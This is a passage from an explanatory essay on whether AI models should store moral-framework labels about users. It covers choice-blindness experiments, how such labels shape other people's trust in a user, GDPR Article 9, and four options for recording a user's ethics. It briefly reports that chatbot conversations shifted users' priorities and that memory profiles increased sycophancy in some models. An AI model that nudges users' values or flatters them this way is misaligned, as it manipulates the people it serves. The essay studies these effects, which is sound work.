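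Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, instead told ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to help people think without recommending anything. Among 200 Americans, these conversations moved priorities from social interests towards personal ones by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, compared with reading a fixed AI-written text. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task.

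### Whether users would correct a wrong label

Letting users edit a label helps only if they notice that it is wrong, and people can be bad at noticing changes to the moral views they have stated. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some of the statements were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions underneath, so someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor e-mail now appeared to have agreed that they should. The experimenters then asked participants to explain their ratings, including two of the reversed ones.

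People corrected a reversed answer, or said afterwards that something had seemed wrong, in only 47% of cases. About 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of a view they had just expressed. Even when the original rating was at the end of the scale, 31% of reversals went unnoticed. Hall and colleagues call this failure to notice choice blindness.

One of the statements was close to a framework label. It defined being moral as following society's rules rather than weighing consequences, and the trick reversed it. Few deontologists would equate morality with society's rules, but the contrast is similar to the one between deontology and consequentialism. People were no better at spotting this reversal than the others.

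Similar effects occur on screens. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI-written replies, and the next page sometimes presented the rejected reply as their choice. They missed 91% of these swaps, though most had little reason to care about the texts. The closest parallel to a stored label is a political experiment in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013), in which researchers altered Swedish voters' survey answers and then summarized the altered answers in a score. The voters detected at most 22% of the changes, and 92% accepted the false score.

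Accepting a false answer as their own may also affect how people see themselves. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made voters think of themselves, at least briefly, as more open to rival candidates. But in an Argentine study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, altering people's answers did not change how they intended to vote. People were less confident about the altered answers, even when they had not noticed the change.

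How far this carries over to chat is uncertain. Hall's participants had good reason to trust a sheet with their own ratings on it, whereas a label is a machine's interpretation and may be easier to dispute. But a user who has never studied ethics may not know what "utilitarian" implies, and many users will never open the memory page to see the label. Nobody seems to have tested whether users object to false framework labels planted in an assistant.

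Even imperfect checking would help. If 30% of labels were wrong and users corrected 47% of those, 16% of all labels would still be wrong. If users caught only 9%, as in Wu's experiment, 27% would still be wrong.

### How other people might see the user

A label could also reach other people, such as a relative who shares the account or an employer who provides the assistant. In 2016, Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett found across five studies that participants saw people who rejected sacrificial harm as more moral and trustworthy than people who accepted it. In economic games, participants also entrusted more money to those who rejected it.

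In 2018, Everett, Crockett and two colleagues examined impartial beneficence separately and found a weaker preference against people who show it. Participants were less keen to have a friend or spouse who treated strangers and family alike, but did not mind a political leader who did. The word "utilitarian" covers both impartial beneficence and willingness to sacrifice one person to save others, so Grace could lose people's trust because they assume she would push the man off the footbridge, which she refuses to do.

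### What EU data law says

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations from processing personal data revealing "religious or philosophical beliefs" unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 9 also covers data that reveal protected facts indirectly, by inference, in a case where publishing the name of someone's partner could disclose their sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so a wrong moral label could also fall under Article 9.

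The Court does not seem to have decided whether a moral framework label reveals a philosophical belief. A note that Grace says she accepts utilitarianism very probably reveals one. It is less clear whether a score based on her trolley answers does, because a company could argue that the score describes a pattern of answers and not a belief. Grace could reply that the company chose to name the pattern after a philosophical theory.

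The GDPR also gives people a right to see their data and to have inaccurate data corrected. But it is hard to tell whether a framework label is inaccurate, because no accepted test establishes who is a utilitarian. Whatever the law requires, Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that value profiles are sensitive and that nobody should use one without informed consent that the user can withdraw. They also warn that someone could use a profile to write more persuasive messages, and recommend telling users when content reflects their values.

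### Four ways to record a user's ethics

| What the assistant keeps | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No summary | It cannot mislabel anyone | The user has to explain her views again |
| A label she can edit | She can read and dispute it in seconds | It implies views she never expressed |
| Scores with ranges | They show how weak the evidence is | A few answers give very wide ranges |
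| Her stated views, with dates and contexts | It preserves her reasons and exceptions | It holds more sensitive detail and takes longer to check |

Keeping no profile of the user is safest for privacy, but it does not make the advice neutral. Without a profile, the model in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study was a better match for people who prioritize care for others than for people who prioritize power or status. Users with less common priorities would have to correct for the mismatch themselves.

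Even an inaccurate label has an advantage if users can edit it, because they can understand one word and object to it. Few people would read pages of notes, and nobody can argue with a profile they never see. An assistant that inferred the label could show the answers behind it and ask whether the word fits. That might help people spot mistakes, but researchers have yet to test it. Ranges around scores are also untested in this setting, and users may ignore them.

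A record of stated views has more evidence behind it, though all of it is indirect. Sorensen and colleagues' results support keeping a person's own answers, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh's support retrieving only the few that bear on the question. Recording the date and context of each answer is sensible because answers change within weeks, but nobody has measured the benefit. A detailed record could also increase sycophancy, as memory profiles did in some models.

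For most users, a short record that they have agreed to and can delete therefore seems best. When Grace asks about her father, the assistant could retrieve her remark about receiving help when she was poor, note when she made it, and ask whether she feels a similar debt to him.
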